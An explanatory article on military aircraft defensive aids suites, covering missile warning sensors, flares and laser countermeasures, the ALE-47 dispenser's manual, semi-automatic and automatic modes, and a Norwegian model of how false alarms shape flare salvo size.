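# Automatic countermeasure dispensing and defensive aids suites on military aircraft

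## How aircraft detect and answer a missile, and how little time they have

A defensive aids suite protects a military aircraft from missiles. It has sensors that detect an attack, countermeasures that divert the missile, and a computer that links the two. On many aircraft, the crew can set the computer to release decoys or aim a laser automatically when a sensor detects a missile. Much of the design is meant to counter the man-portable air-defence system (MANPADS), a missile that one person can carry and fire from the shoulder. These missiles most threaten aircraft that fly low and slowly. *Aircraft Infrared Principles, Signatures, Threats, and Countermeasures* (White, 2012), a US Navy primer, attributes most American aircraft losses of the preceding years to them.

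In *Survival Skills*, a trade-journal survey of helicopter protection, Scott (2023) describes the early equipment as a collection of unconnected devices. The crew had to read the warning, work out what it meant, and then fly a rehearsed manoeuvre or release a countermeasure. Threats grew more complex while the time to respond stayed very short, so manufacturers added a software controller to link the devices. It ranks the threats and computes a response at what Scott calls "machine speed".

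### What the missile homes on

A radar-guided missile steers by radio waves that a transmitter sends out and the aircraft reflects. The aircraft can pick up the transmitted waves, so a radar warning receiver can alert the crew while the enemy is still tracking. The signal's frequency and pattern help to identify the radar.

Heat-seeking missiles need no transmitter because they home in on the infrared radiation from an aircraft's engines, exhaust and skin, which stand out against a cold sky. White prints an image of an aircraft that a commercial infrared camera took nose-on from 23 nautical miles (about 43 km). Early shoulder-fired missiles such as the Soviet SA-7 responded only to the hottest parts, the tailpipe and the exhaust, so they mostly attacked jets from behind. Jackman (2011), in *Pre-emptive Infrared Countermeasures*, a doctoral thesis from Cranfield University, explains that later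 models cool their detectors, so they can sense cooler parts of the aircraft and attack from a wider range of angles.

Since the seeker only receives, a gunner can aim, lock on and fire without emitting anything that the aircraft could detect. The first sign of danger is the flash of the launch. Survival then depends, White writes, on an effective countermeasure "within the next few seconds". Even the flash is easy to miss. The Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security* (2006), a report to the US Congress on protecting airliners, judged that a flight crew without a warning system would be unlikely to have any indication of a launch. (A few shoulder-fired missiles follow a laser beam or an operator's commands instead of heat. They take more skill to use, and the countermeasures described below do little against them.)

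### Three kinds of missile warner

A missile warner consists of sensors on the aircraft's skin connected to a processor. According to Emsopedia's online entry *Missile Warning System*, each sensor typically covers a cone of about 100 degrees, so four cover the full circle around the aircraft. One or two more can cover the space above or below it.

Most missile warning sensors in service have worked in the ultraviolet. A burning rocket motor radiates across the spectrum, including the ultraviolet. Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs one band of the sun's ultraviolet almost completely, so at low altitude that band is nearly dark and a rocket plume shows up clearly. Almost all other sources in the band are man-made, so the sensors have more difficulty over towns. Their range is short because air scatters ultraviolet. Emsopedia puts it at roughly 3 to 5 km, about the reach of the missiles.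 At high altitude there is less ozone overhead to block sunlight in the band, so plumes stand out less. Newer rocket propellants also burn with dimmer plumes, and *Two-color infrared missile warning sensors*, a 2005 paper, reported that ultraviolet sensors detect those missiles much later.

Infrared warners detect the same plume from farther away, because air transmits infrared better than ultraviolet. They may also pick up the hot body of the missile after its motor has burned out. But sunlight, warm ground and many man-made heat sources also radiate in the infrared, and the processor has to pick out the missile from among them. The 2005 paper said that the resulting false alarms had so far kept infrared sensors out of missile warning systems. Emsopedia still repeats this statement, but it is out of date. The US Air Force was already developing an infrared warner for its large transports,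 and the Pentagon test office's 2005 summary, *Large Aircraft Infrared Countermeasures (LAIRCM)*, listed earlier warning than the ultraviolet model provided as one of its aims. In 2023 Scott described a general move from ultraviolet to infrared, with one Italian system in series production since 2021. Much of the improvement comes from faster processors and larger sensor arrays. Some designs also compare two infrared bands, since a rocket plume and a sunlit roof differ in how much they emit in each.

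The third type is a small pulse-Doppler radar. It transmits pulses and measures the shift in frequency of the echo, which shows how fast an object is approaching. It can also measure distance and so calculate the time to impact directly, and it works whether or not the missile's motor is burning. But a shoulder-fired missile returns a weak echo, which can delay the warning, and other radio sources can cause false alarms. The radar's transmissions can also reveal the aircraft's presence.

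### Flares, chaff and directed infrared countermeasures

A flare is a burning decoy that draws a heat-seeking missile away from the aircraft. A conventional flare burns at around 2,000 kelvin and has to outshine the aircraft in the wavelengths the missile uses. Dispensers respond to each alarm by ejecting a set of flares, called a salvo. Flares are cheap and have protected aircraft for decades. But they can start fires on the ground, and newer missiles have some ability to reject them, so manufacturers now sell several kinds.

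Chaff does the same job against radar. It is a cloud of thin reflective strips. Modern cartridges hold thousands of aluminium-coated glass fibres, according to the website Military Machine. The cloud returns an echo at least as large as the aircraft's and hangs in the air while the aircraft flies out of it. Older radar seekers may steer into the cloud, but modern pulse-Doppler radars can filter much of it out because it barely moves compared with the aircraft.

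A directed infrared countermeasure (DIRCM) is a turret mounted on the aircraft that points a lamp or laser at the incoming missile and sends pulses into its seeker. The pulses mix with the aircraft's own heat signal and make the target appear to lie in another direction, so the missile steers away. Earlier jammers spread the light of a hot lamp over a wide area, which left too little intensity to disrupt later seekers. White recounts a test programme from the early 1970s in which 17 Redeye missiles in a row missed a drone with such a jammer running, and the eighteenth hit when the operators switched the jammer off. White warns against reading much into this, since the Redeye was unusually easy to jam and later missiles did not miss as often or as widely. A laser achieves the needed intensity with a narrow beam, which must be aimed accurately, so a DIRCM needs the missile warner to provide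 the missile's direction as well as an alarm.

### One engagement, second by second

Published estimates put the time from launch to impact at about 3 seconds for a missile fired from 1 km, 7 seconds from 3 km and 11 seconds from 5 km. These times are approximate and vary with the missile type and the aircraft's course. Across these estimates, each extra kilometre adds about 2 seconds, which implies a speed near 500 metres per second once the missile is under way.

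A missile fired from 2 km away should reach the aircraft in about 5 seconds. In Jackman's model of an early shoulder-fired missile, a small charge throws the missile out of the tube at 30 metres per second, and the main motor lights half a second later, when the missile has travelled 15 metres and is clear of the gunner. The burning motor gives the warner a strong signal. Designers aim for the warner to classify the detection as a real missile, a step called declaration, within about a second of ignition, so the alarm comes roughly 1.5 seconds after launch.

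The alarm goes to the control computer. In one widely sold European suite that Scott describes, the computer starts the flare programme and alerts the crew to the missile with light and sound as the flares leave the aircraft.

A flare needs up to a second to reach full brightness, which brings the total time to about 2.5 seconds. It then has to separate from the aircraft while the seeker follows it. Jackman's model seeker has a field of view 1.9 degrees wide, or about 33 metres across at 1 km, and the flare and the aircraft are briefly both inside it. As they move apart, the missile turns towards the brighter source until the aircraft drops out of view. Most heat-seeking missiles cannot search for a target again once in flight. The flare should burn for around 4 seconds so that it does not go out while the missile could still pick up the aircraft.

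At a launch range of 1 km, the same sequence brings the flares to full brightness only half a second before the missile arrives, even with no person involved.

Subtracting the half second before the motor lights, the second for declaration and the second for the flare to build up gives an upper limit on the time left, because the flare and the aircraft also need time to separate.

| Distance of launch | Time to impact | Most that is left for a person |
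|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 3 s | 0.5 s |
| 2 km | 5 s | 2.5 s |
| 3 km | 7 s | 4.5 s |
| 5 km | 11 s | 8.5 s |

The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on mid-air collisions, a familiar yardstick for pilot reaction time, allows 12.5 seconds for a pilot to notice another aircraft and get out of its way. More than 6 of those seconds are for seeing the aircraft and realising that it is on a collision course, steps that a missile alarm would replace, and 2 are for the aircraft to respond. That leaves 4 seconds to decide which way to turn and 0.4 to move the controls. The comparison is loose, because choosing a turn is a different task from answering a missile alarm, but if the same 4.4 seconds applied, a pilot who has to think about the alarm could act in time only at ranges of about 3 km or more.

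A crew member who keeps a thumb on the release and presses at every alarm would be much faster. If that takes one second, the limit moves in to about 1.25 km. But this person is not checking the alarms, so the release depends on the warner as much as an automatic one would. White notes that shoulder-fired shots in Iraq came from less than 1 km to 2 km, which leaves time for a reflex at best.

Crews can save time by releasing flares before any alarm, for instance on the approach to a dangerous airfield. In Jackman's simulations, flares released around the moment of launch worked against most of the missiles modelled, including some that could reject flares. But an aircraft carries a limited number of flares, and the crew has to guess where the gunner is.

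### Why a faster alarm is a less certain one

A warner could save time by declaring sooner, but it would then make more declarations when no missile is attacking the aircraft. These false alarms occur because of the signals available to the sensor.

In a single image a distant rocket motor is a small bright point, and so are plenty of harmless things. What gives the missile away is how the point behaves over time. White lists two clues. A missile on a collision course stays at a nearly constant bearing from the aircraft, while the background slides past. And it gets brighter in a particular way. The power that reaches the sensor, E, depends on the intensity of the source, I, and its distance, R:

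E = I / R²

If the missile closes at a steady speed and its motor burns evenly, the signal grows each second by a fraction equal to 2 divided by the number of seconds to impact. A missile 7 seconds away brightens at about 29% per second, and one 3 seconds away at about 67%. The processor can therefore estimate the time to impact from the growth rate.

Over a tenth of a second, however, a missile 7 seconds from impact brightens by only 3%. A flickering fire or noise in the detector can produce the same change. A real missile also accelerates and its thrust changes, so its brightness rises unevenly at first. Taking more measurements helps, but halving random noise requires four times as many, and the missile closes at about 500 metres per second while the sensor collects them.

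Anything a missile warner's sensor can detect is a potential alarm, as Altinigneli and Gadaleta (2008) note in a conference paper on software for telling missiles from clutter. Engineers therefore set a threshold, the level of confidence at which the warner declares a missile. With a low threshold, the warner declares early and catches nearly every missile, but it also raises many false alarms. A higher threshold reduces false alarms, but the warner then declares some missiles late and misses others. Sensors that extract more information from each tenth of a second, for example by comparing two infrared bands, ease this compromise but do not remove it. White, who calls missile warning the most critical element of aircraft defence and the hardest to achieve, expected that the compromise would "never be completely solved".

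It is also hard to know where a given warner stands on this scale. Live missiles are expensive, so testers fire a limited number at targets on cable cars or raised platforms and rely on simulation for the rest. They measure false alarms separately, by flying the real aircraft with no missile in the air. Combat adds conditions that neither test covered. Missiles hit a US Air Force C-17 transport leaving Baghdad in December 2003 and a C-5 the following month. Both aircraft carried missile defences, and both landed. The Congressional Research Service quotes a senior Air Force official who saw no sign of a malfunction and suspected the placement of the sensors and the way the aircraft were flying.

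## What the manual, semi-automatic and automatic settings leave to the crew

Before aircraft carried missile warning systems, the crew had to watch for missiles themselves. Under *TM 55-1510-220-10*, an older US Army operator's manual, both pilots scan the ground during the flight because the radar warning equipment on board detects radar tracking but not missile launches. The pilot who sees a launch presses a button marked FLARE DISPENSE, takes command of the dispenser, tells the other pilot and keeps firing flares as needed. Except during tests, neither pilot should release countermeasures unless they have seen a launch or received a radar warning.

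Even then, the chaff pattern was set on the dispenser before take-off. The number of bursts, the number of salvos and the intervals between them came from training doctrine. In flight, the pilot only pressed a control to start the pattern.

The AN/ALE-47, which replaced several earlier dispensers, can start releasing a pattern of countermeasures without a crew member pressing a button. BAE Systems' product page, *ALE-47 Airborne Countermeasures Dispenser System*, gives a total of more than 4,000 systems on 37 types of aircraft in 30 countries. The company's brochure, *ALE-47 Airborne countermeasures dispenser system* (2016), lists types ranging from F-16 fighters to C-17 transports and Apache helicopters. On most of these types, a cockpit switch selects manual, semi-automatic or automatic mode, but the meaning of each mode varies by aircraft.

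### From the alarm to the cartridge

*TM 1-1520-240-10*, the operator's manual for the US Army's CH-47D Chinook, a large transport helicopter, describes a fairly simple installation. The missile warner sends its data to the programmer, the dispenser's central computer. The programmer works out a response and sends fire commands to two sequencers, one for each side of the fuselage. A sequencer finds a dispenser that holds the right type of cartridge and sends it a strong electrical pulse. The pulse sets off a squib, a small igniter, and the flare leaves the aircraft. The helicopter has four dispensers, each with room for 30 cartridges.

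Each squib draws its current for 20 milliseconds, according to *TM 55-1520-240-23-10*, the Chinook's maintenance manual, so the wiring adds almost nothing to the second or so that the warner takes to declare a missile. The sequencers also count the remaining cartridges, detect misfires and report both to the programmer.

The programmer runs two pieces of software. The operational flight program manages the system and handles communications and calculations. The mission data file holds details specific to the aircraft and its mission, namely which types of cartridge it carries, how many to release and in what order.

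### Who detects, who chooses and who releases

Symetrics Industries' *AN/ALE-47 CMDS*, a 2012 brochure from the US government's prime contractor for the dispenser, divides an engagement into three steps: recognising the threat, selecting a response and allowing the release. The table uses these steps and adds the bypass mode as described in the Chinook manual.

| Mode | Recognises the threat | Selects the response | Releases |
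|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Crew | Crew, from stored programmes | Crew |
| Semi-automatic | Sensors and dispenser | Dispenser | Crew |
| Automatic | Sensors and dispenser | Dispenser | Dispenser |
| Bypass | Crew | Crew, without stored programmes | Crew |

In automatic mode, no step in the release sequence waits for a person. The brochure's statement that the dispenser "consents to release" is inaccurate, because nothing in the sequence gives consent.

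In manual mode, the crew member recognises the threat and presses a button, which runs a stored programme that sets the type, number and timing of the cartridges. Only bypass lets the pilots fire cartridges directly, without a stored programme. It exists mainly for when the programmer fails.

### One label with four meanings

*TM 1-1520-240-10* defines the Chinook's SEMI and AUTO settings in the same words: both allow the crew to release flares by hand, and both release them automatically on a signal from the warner, "without operator action". The maintenance manual labels both modes "operator/sensor activated". Under the contractor's scheme, the pilot would instead make the final decision on each release in SEMI.

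A note among the flight procedures in *TM 1-1520-240-10* attributes the automatic release in SEMI to "current programming". The effect of the switch position therefore depends on the software. Presumably a different software load could add a consent step to SEMI without changing how the panel looks.

Citizendium's *ALE-47*, an online encyclopedia entry that lists a 2001 US Navy training plan among its references, divides the work differently again. In its account of semi-automatic mode, the crew chooses the type, quantity and sequence of cartridges, and the dispenser schedules and starts the release. The entry is a weak source compared with an operator's manual, but it shows how loosely people use the term "semi-automatic".

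The F-16 fighter supplies a fourth version. Darland (1998), in *F-16 A/B Mid-Life Update Production Tape M1*, describes the cockpit of upgraded Dutch, Norwegian, Danish and Belgian aircraft in a guide that Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, wrote for pilots. These F-16s had a different dispenser from the ALE-47, but with the same five positions on the mode switch: OFF, STBY, MAN, SEMI and AUTO. In that version of the software, SEMI and AUTO worked identically to MAN. A switch for a missile warner was on the panel, but as a provision for later growth. (Belgian aircraft carried a different radar warning system, whose signals could start a semi-automatic or automatic release.)

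| Source | In semi-automatic mode, selects the response | Starts the release |
|---|---|---|
| *TM 1-1520-240-10* (Chinook) | Dispenser | Dispenser |
| Symetrics Industries (ALE-47 in general) | Dispenser | Crew |
| Citizendium (ALE-47 in general) | Crew | Dispenser, once the crew has chosen |
| Darland (F-16, 1998 software) | Crew | Crew |

Together, the four sources cover every possible combination. For the Chinook, the operator's manual is better evidence than a brochure, because the manual governs that one aircraft while a brochure outlines what the equipment can do for many customers. But someone who knows only that an aircraft was flying "in semi-automatic" cannot tell whether anyone approved the release.

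### Two kinds of consent

The word "consent" has a similar problem. In the contractor's version of semi-automatic mode, the sensors detect a threat, the dispenser prepares a response, and a crew member approves that one release.

The F-16's consent switch, a four-way switch on the control stick, works differently. Pushing it forward releases the flares or chaff that the pilot selected earlier. According to Darland, pulling it back gives the radar jammer consent to transmit as necessary, and pushing it to the right returns the jammer to listening only. With consent, the jammer can respond to each radar it detects without further action by the pilot. A cockpit light shows that the jammer is free to transmit, but not whether it is transmitting.

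This standing consent is closer to automatic mode than to approval of a single release. A Chinook pilot who turns the switch to AUTO also consents in advance to whatever the dispenser does next, and can withdraw that consent by turning the switch back. The main difference is convenience, since the F-16 pilot can do this without letting go of the stick.

In 1998, F-16 pilots had to trigger every release of flares themselves. When a threat called for a response, a recorded voice could say "counter" twice, and the pilot then started the dispenser or the jammer. The pilot could also slap a second switch, outboard of the throttle, to release one preset programme. A slap is about as fast as a human response can be, and it was enough because the programme had been chosen earlier, at a calmer moment.

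At short range, the crew has time only for a reflex, so having them approve an individual release adds little except delay. Approval helps most when the crew already knows something the sensors cannot supply, such as that friendly troops are firing rockets just below.

### The controls that stay with the crew

Even in automatic mode, the crew can still prevent or add a release in several ways. On the Chinook, a safety pin inserted in its switch in the aft cabin cuts the 28-volt supply that fires the squibs, so neither the computer nor any button can release a flare. *TM 55-1520-240-23-10* describes a second safeguard, a sensor on the aft landing gear that disables the dispenser while the helicopter's weight is on its wheels. Mechanics can bypass the sensor for tests.

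Older dispensers also had a separate arming switch, which the pilot moved to ARM once airborne and back to SAFE before landing. On the ALE-47, the mode switch also does this job. *TM 1-1520-240-10* cautions the crew to turn it to OFF or standby for take-offs and landings, and suggests the pin as extra protection. That is sensible at a secure airfield, where a stray flare could burn people or start a fire. The decision is harder at an airfield within reach of shoulder-fired missiles, where the aircraft may need its flares during take-off or landing.

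In flight, the most important control after the mode switch is probably the MWS (missile warning system) switch, which connects the warner to the dispenser or disconnects it. With the warner disconnected, a dispenser in AUTO works much as it does in manual, because only the crew can release flares. An indicator shows that the input is off. Other switches block particular groups of cartridges, so the crew can disable one type of flare and keep the others available.

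In manual, semi-automatic and automatic modes, either pilot can also release flares by pressing a button on the control grip. Crew members in the cabin can do so with four hand-held switches, two on each side, which is useful because a person at a window may see a launch that the warner failed to detect. A guarded jettison switch empties the dispensers in an emergency. It works in the air even with the mode switch at OFF, but not with the safety pin in place.

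With these controls, the crew can add a release at any moment with a single press, but in AUTO, or in SEMI as the Army programmed it, they cannot reject one alarm and accept the next. To prevent an automatic release, they have to change the mode or disconnect the warner before the alarm, and the change then applies to every alarm until someone reverses it. Pilots who distrust the warner over a particular town can switch it off while they cross the town, but they have no automatic protection during that time.

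### The decisions people make before take-off

Neither the crew nor the dispenser invents a response during the attack, so someone must have decided it earlier. The ALE-47's programmer unit applies rules and settings that people loaded before the flight, although BAE's product page describes the system as so advanced that "it thinks for itself". Much of the human judgement in an automatic release goes into those rules and settings.

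The mission data file is sometimes written by the pilot and sometimes by people further from the cockpit. On the upgraded European F-16s, the pilot built the file during normal mission planning, with up to 16 dispensing programmes, carried it to the aircraft on a data cartridge and typically reviewed it in the cockpit before take-off. The pilot therefore knew fairly well what pressing the dispense button would release. The file also set which voice messages the pilot would hear and the number of remaining flares that would trigger a low-stock warning.

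In the US Air Force, specialists more often do this work. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35* describes rewriting these files as a core mission of the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing in Florida. When a threat changes, a reprogramming centre normally sends the flying units a message. The service calls a real update PACER WARE and an exercise that rehearses one SERENE BYTE. Under the US Air Force's *8FWI10-101* (2013), an instruction for the fighter wing at Kunsan in South Korea, a specialist pilot first briefs the operations group commander on what the change will do, and nobody may reprogram an aircraft until that commander approves. The gap between messages can be a few hours in an exercise or several months for routine software. At Yokota in Japan, according to the US Air Force, an electronic warfare specialist loads the new data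 into the dispenser, the missile warner and the laser jammer.

*TM 55-1520-240-23-10* requires Army maintainers to check the file version against the unit's records, or with the officer responsible for the unit's survivability equipment, before loading a Chinook. Another maintenance manual, *TM 55-1520-240-T*, includes a ground test in which technicians work through the operating modes and compare the sequence of cartridges with the one in the file. This test can detect a dispenser that departs from its file, but not a file that prescribes the wrong response.

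A pilot who presses the button by mistake wastes one salvo, but a wrong entry in a mission data file produces the same wrong response to every alarm of that type, on every aircraft that has loaded the file, until someone corrects it. However, the people who write the file have far longer than a few seconds to decide, and they can use intelligence and test results that no crew could consult in flight. On balance, they are probably better placed than the crew to choose the number and timing of flares. But they cannot judge whether a particular alarm is real, because they cannot know what will be in front of the sensor.

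Commanders are pressing for faster updates. Aronson's 2023 article *Breathing AIR into MDF reprogramming* reported that the 350th was evaluating a quicker process for wartime, and quoted the head of Air Combat Command on the need to reprogram "at the speed of relevance". The wing's commander, Colonel Larry Fenner, later went to a trade show to look for software to automate parts of the job, and told Air & Space Forces Magazine he was "not sold yet". Faster updates would leave fewer aircraft flying with old data, but they would also reduce the time available for checking, and having that time is the main advantage of deciding on the ground.

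Two more decisions, the flare mix and the dispensing mode, come before the threat appears. *TM 1-1520-240-10* prescribes equal numbers of three flare types in each dispenser for flights into threatened areas, and only the unit commander may authorise a different mix. The manual instructs the crew to select manual, semi-automatic or automatic "as required", so the choice depends on the mission, the commander's orders and the crew's own judgement. With the switch in AUTO and the warner connected, the Chinook's pilots have already made their main decision about flares by the time a missile is in the air, though they can still manoeuvre and release more flares manually.

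### Newer dispensers

BAE Systems' successor to the ALE-47, the Smart D2, automates more of the choice of countermeasure. The brochure *Smart D2 system*, which the company cleared for publication in 2018, presents it as an addition to existing warners, including the widely used Common Missile Warning System. The ALE-47's sequencer selects among cartridges with fixed properties, while the Smart D2 can also reprogram a "smart" cartridge to suit the missile that the warner has detected. It also tracks the number, position and remaining life of the cartridges on board. The brochure describes detection, declaration and the type of cartridge as "agnostic to the crew", which seems to mean that the crew need not be involved in any of them.

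BAE Systems has also made a somewhat different case for it. *U.S. Navy awards $13.5M Agreement for Smart D2™ Technology*, a 2022 press release, describes a regularly updated database of known threats from which the programmer takes the cartridge type, quantity and intervals. It adds that two-way communication will help pilots "make more informed decisions on the spot". The two descriptions may both be true, because better information on the state of the dispenser can help a pilot decide whether to continue a mission, even when the pilot has no part in the release. The brochure's list of compatible stores also includes interceptors that destroy an incoming missile instead of decoying it, which would make the same automatic release a use of force.

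European manufacturers have also built the dispenser's controls into the central computer of the defensive aids suite. In Saab's IDAS-310, a Swedish suite that Scott dates to May 2023, one controller receives warnings from missile and laser sensors, and from a radar warning receiver if the customer wants one. It also controls the flare and chaff dispensers, so it can release countermeasures as soon as the suite has identified the threat. A colour display shows the crew what the sensors have found. The suite follows a NATO standard that lets the controller recognise the type of each smart cartridge automatically and communicate with it in flight. This makes it less likely that the cartridges in the rack will differ from those listed in the mission data file, which is a long-standing mistake.

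## A Norwegian calculation of what false alarms cost

In automatic mode, the dispenser releases a salvo of flares after every alarm, so false alarms use up flares that the crew cannot replace until they land. A larger salvo is more likely to decoy a missile but leaves the aircraft with fewer salvos, and whoever writes the mission data file has to balance these effects when choosing the salvo size.

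*Optimisation of Flare and Chaff Programs* (Hovland, 2006) works out this trade-off for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, which was trying to improve the defensive aids suites of Norway's air force. Hovland asked several leading specialists whether anyone had a comparable model, and found none. Other analysts either simulated missions with random numbers, which gives results but not much insight into them, or studied what it takes to decoy a particular missile, which ignores how many flares remain afterwards. A Danish doctoral thesis, *Decision Support System for Fighter Pilots* (Randleff, 2007), describes the same problem, in which warnings can be false and a pilot who releases more than necessary may have nothing left later.

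### The assumptions

The aircraft takes off with a fixed number of flares and releases the same number at every alarm. Missile attacks come at random, independently of one another, at a constant average rate. False alarms also come at random and at a constant average rate, independently of the attacks. If a flight can expect m events of one kind on average, the chance of exactly k of them follows the Poisson distribution:

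P(k) = e^(−m) · m^k / k!

In the model, attacks and false alarms use up the same supply of flares, and a false alarm does no other harm than wasting a salvo. Once the flares are gone, the aircraft flies on without them and survives any further attack only by luck. The model includes no crew member who might reject an alarm, so it fits a dispenser in automatic mode or a crew that releases flares at every alarm.

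To keep the algebra manageable, Hovland treats an attack as instantaneous, although it lasts about 3 to 10 seconds, and deducts a salvo even for a missile that the warner fails to detect. These errors matter little on a flight of several hours in which false alarms use up most of the flares.

### Surviving one attack

The chance of surviving a single attack while flares remain is

ρ' = ρ0 + pD · pCME · (1 − ρ0)

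Here ρ0 is the chance of surviving without countermeasures because the missile malfunctions or misses, and 1 − ρ0 is the chance that the missile would otherwise bring the aircraft down. The aircraft survives such a missile only if the warner detects it, with probability pD, and the salvo decoys it, with probability pCME, so the formula multiplies the two probabilities.

If an undefended aircraft survives 10% of attacks, the warner detects 97% of missiles and a salvo of five flares decoys 90% of the missiles it is released against, then ρ' = 0.1 + 0.97 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.89. With a perfect salvo, ρ' would be 0.973. The remaining 2.7% comes from missiles that the warner missed, so better flares cannot reduce it.

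To get from one attack to a whole mission, Hovland adds up every possible sequence of attacks and false alarms, and keeps track of when the last salvo goes. The full formula is long, but when attacks are rare it comes very close to a simple sum:

chance of loss ≈ attacks per hour × [hours with flares × (1 − ρ') + hours without flares × (1 − ρ0)]

Salvo size affects both terms, because more flares per salvo raise ρ' and lengthen the expected time that the aircraft flies with empty dispensers.

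### Thirty flares on a five-hour flight

Just before the numerical examples, Hovland lists these inputs:

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| False alarms | 0.5 per hour |
| Missile attacks | 0.0005 per hour |
| Chance that the warner detects a shoulder-fired missile | 97% |
| Chance of surviving an attack without countermeasures | 10% |
| Flares on board | 30 |
| Missiles in the area | more than 400 |

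(The list calls the 10% an attack probability, which is a slip. The formulas use it as a chance of survival.)

The numbers are unclassified and illustrative, and the effectiveness of each salvo is hypothetical. Hovland thinks the numbers might correspond to the intensity of the wars in Afghanistan or Iraq, but warns in bold type that "no conclusions should be drawn about operational behaviour" from them.

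The first example compares salvos of 1, 2, 5, 15 and 30 flares on a five-hour flight. The survival figures in the table below are Hovland's, and the time without flares is calculated from the same inputs. The table omits the one-flare salvo because Hovland's survival and loss figures for it contradict each other, though by either figure it does much worse than the five-flare salvo.

| Flares per salvo | Salvos on board | Assumed chance of decoying the missile | Average time without flares | Mission survival |
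|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 75% | almost none | 99.939% |
| 5 | 6 | 90% | 2 minutes | 99.970% |
| 15 | 2 | 95% | 1 h 44 min | 99.910% |
| 30 | 1 | 100% | 3 h 10 min | 99.855% |

Salvos of five flares give the highest survival rate of the sizes tested. Survival rates are high for every size because attacks are rare, but the aircraft is shot down about once in 3,300 missions with salvos of five and about once in 690 with salvos of 30.

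The 30-flare salvo gives the worst result in the table, even though it never fails against a missile that the warner detects. It uses all the aircraft's flares at the first alarm, and a five-hour flight has a 92% chance of at least one false alarm. On average, the aircraft spends more than three of the five hours without flares.

Setting the false alarm rate to zero in the same calculation reverses the ranking. The 30-flare salvo becomes the best choice, with one loss in about 14,000 missions, because a second attack on the same flight is so unlikely that there is little reason to save flares for it. With salvos of five, removing the false alarms improves the result only slightly, to one loss in about 3,500. False alarms are therefore almost the only reason to ration flares on this flight. They do most of their harm indirectly, by forcing the aircraft to use a weaker salvo than it otherwise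 could.

Hovland also points out that an aircraft is safer with salvos of five flares than with salvos of two, because each larger salvo works so much better. Some specialists had deliberately kept salvos small so that the aircraft would never fly with empty dispensers. Salvos of two almost guarantee this, while with salvos of five there is about a 4% chance that false alarms alone will empty the dispensers before the five hours are over.

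### How quickly the dispensers empty

Longer flights make large salvos harder to justify. At 0.5 false alarms an hour, a seven-hour flight can expect 3.5 of them. If the aircraft carries three salvos of ten flares, three false alarms empty it. The chance of three or more is one minus the chance of none, one or two:

1 − e^(−3.5) × (1 + 3.5 + 3.5²/2) ≈ 0.68

If the 30 flares are divided into six salvos of five, it takes six false alarms to use them all. The same calculation, carried up to five alarms, gives about a 14% chance that the aircraft will run out before the end of the flight without anyone having fired at it. With the larger salvo and the same warner, the chance is 68%.

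Hovland makes a rougher estimate of how long the salvos last by dividing their number by the false alarm rate. At 0.5 false alarms an hour, six salvos last about 12 hours on average, three last about 6 and one lasts about 2. A mission planner could use this to rule out a salvo size with which the countermeasures would probably run out before the flight ends.

In another example, Hovland calculates how effective a large salvo would have to be on a seven-hour surveillance flight to make up for the flares running out sooner. The alternative is to release single flares, each of which decoys half of the missiles it is released against. Hovland's printed answers match a rate of one false alarm an hour, twice the rate in the list of inputs, but the text does not mention the change. The table gives the printed answers and recalculated answers for the listed rate.

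| Flares per salvo | Effectiveness needed at 0.5 false alarms an hour | At 1 false alarm an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 52% | 65% |
| 10 | 70% | 118% |
| 15 | 95% | 176% |
| 30 | 180% | 351% |

A success rate above 100% is impossible. At the listed false alarm rate, a ten-flare salvo that works 70% of the time is as good as single flares that work half the time. If that rate doubles, even a perfect ten-flare salvo is worse than the single flares.

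Hovland also considers a hypothetical three-month deployment in which a detachment of six aircraft flies 560 two-hour missions. The detachment has a 77% chance of losing no aircraft if it uses single flares that work half the time, and a more than 90% chance if it uses five-flare salvos that work 90% of the time.

### How sensitive the warner should be

Engineers partly choose the false alarm rate when they set the warner's threshold. *Quantitative optimisation of expendable countermeasures* (Hovland, 2006), a conference paper from later the same year, describes how the risk of running out of flares limits the false alarm rate that users will accept, which leads to warners that detect fewer missiles.

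In the model, lowering the threshold improves survival as long as the gain from detecting more missiles exceeds the loss from running out of flares sooner. At the best setting, the gain and loss from a further small change are equal.

The best threshold depends on the length of the flight. Suppose that lowering it would raise detection from 97% to 98% and double the false alarms to one an hour, for an aircraft with six salvos of five. On a five-hour flight, the better detection would save one aircraft in about 50,000 missions, but the extra false alarms would lead to the loss of one in about 5,600, so the lower threshold is clearly worse. On a two-hour flight, the lower threshold is better, because it would save one aircraft in about 120,000 missions and lead to the loss of one in about 440,000.

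Hovland therefore suggests that the warner could measure its own background noise in flight and adjust the threshold to suit the mission. This is sensible in principle, but the alarm's reliability would then change during the flight, which a crew might find hard to follow.

### One real alarm in a thousand

At Hovland's rates, an aircraft is attacked once in 2,000 hours of flying, and its missile warner raises a false alarm once every two hours. That makes 1,000 false alarms for each attack, so only about one alarm in a thousand is real, even though the warner detects 97% of missiles.

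The cause is the base rate, which is how often the real event happens. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, described the same effect in cars. Even if a collision warner has a high detection rate and a low false alarm rate, most of its warnings can be false because collisions are rare. Parasuraman and colleagues also noted that people dislike false warnings. The US Army met this problem when it withdrew a missile warner in Iraq.

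It may seem absurd to release flares at an alarm that is false 999 times out of 1,000. Whether it makes sense depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the chance that the alarm is real, B the benefit of acting when it is real, and C the cost of acting when it is false. Acting gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p, so it pays when pB is greater than (1 − p)C. Rearranged, this gives the rule:

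p > C / (B + C)

Doctors call the rule the treatment threshold. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives Pauker and Kassirer's classic version as 1/(1 + B/H), where H is the harm of treating a healthy patient. Replacing H with C makes the two formulas identical. A doctor who cannot run any more tests should treat a patient if the probability of disease is above this threshold, which can be very low when the treatment is mild and the disease is deadly.

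Hovland does not use this rule, but the numbers for it can be taken from the model. Once the warner has detected a real missile, a five-flare salvo raises the chance of survival from 10% to 91%, so B is 0.81. Wasting one of six salvos at the start of a five-hour flight matters only if the other five run out and a missile then arrives. It lowers the chance of surviving the mission by about 0.000033, which is C. The threshold is therefore about 0.00004, or one in 25,000. If an alarm has a one in a thousand chance of being real, that probability is more than 20 times the threshold.

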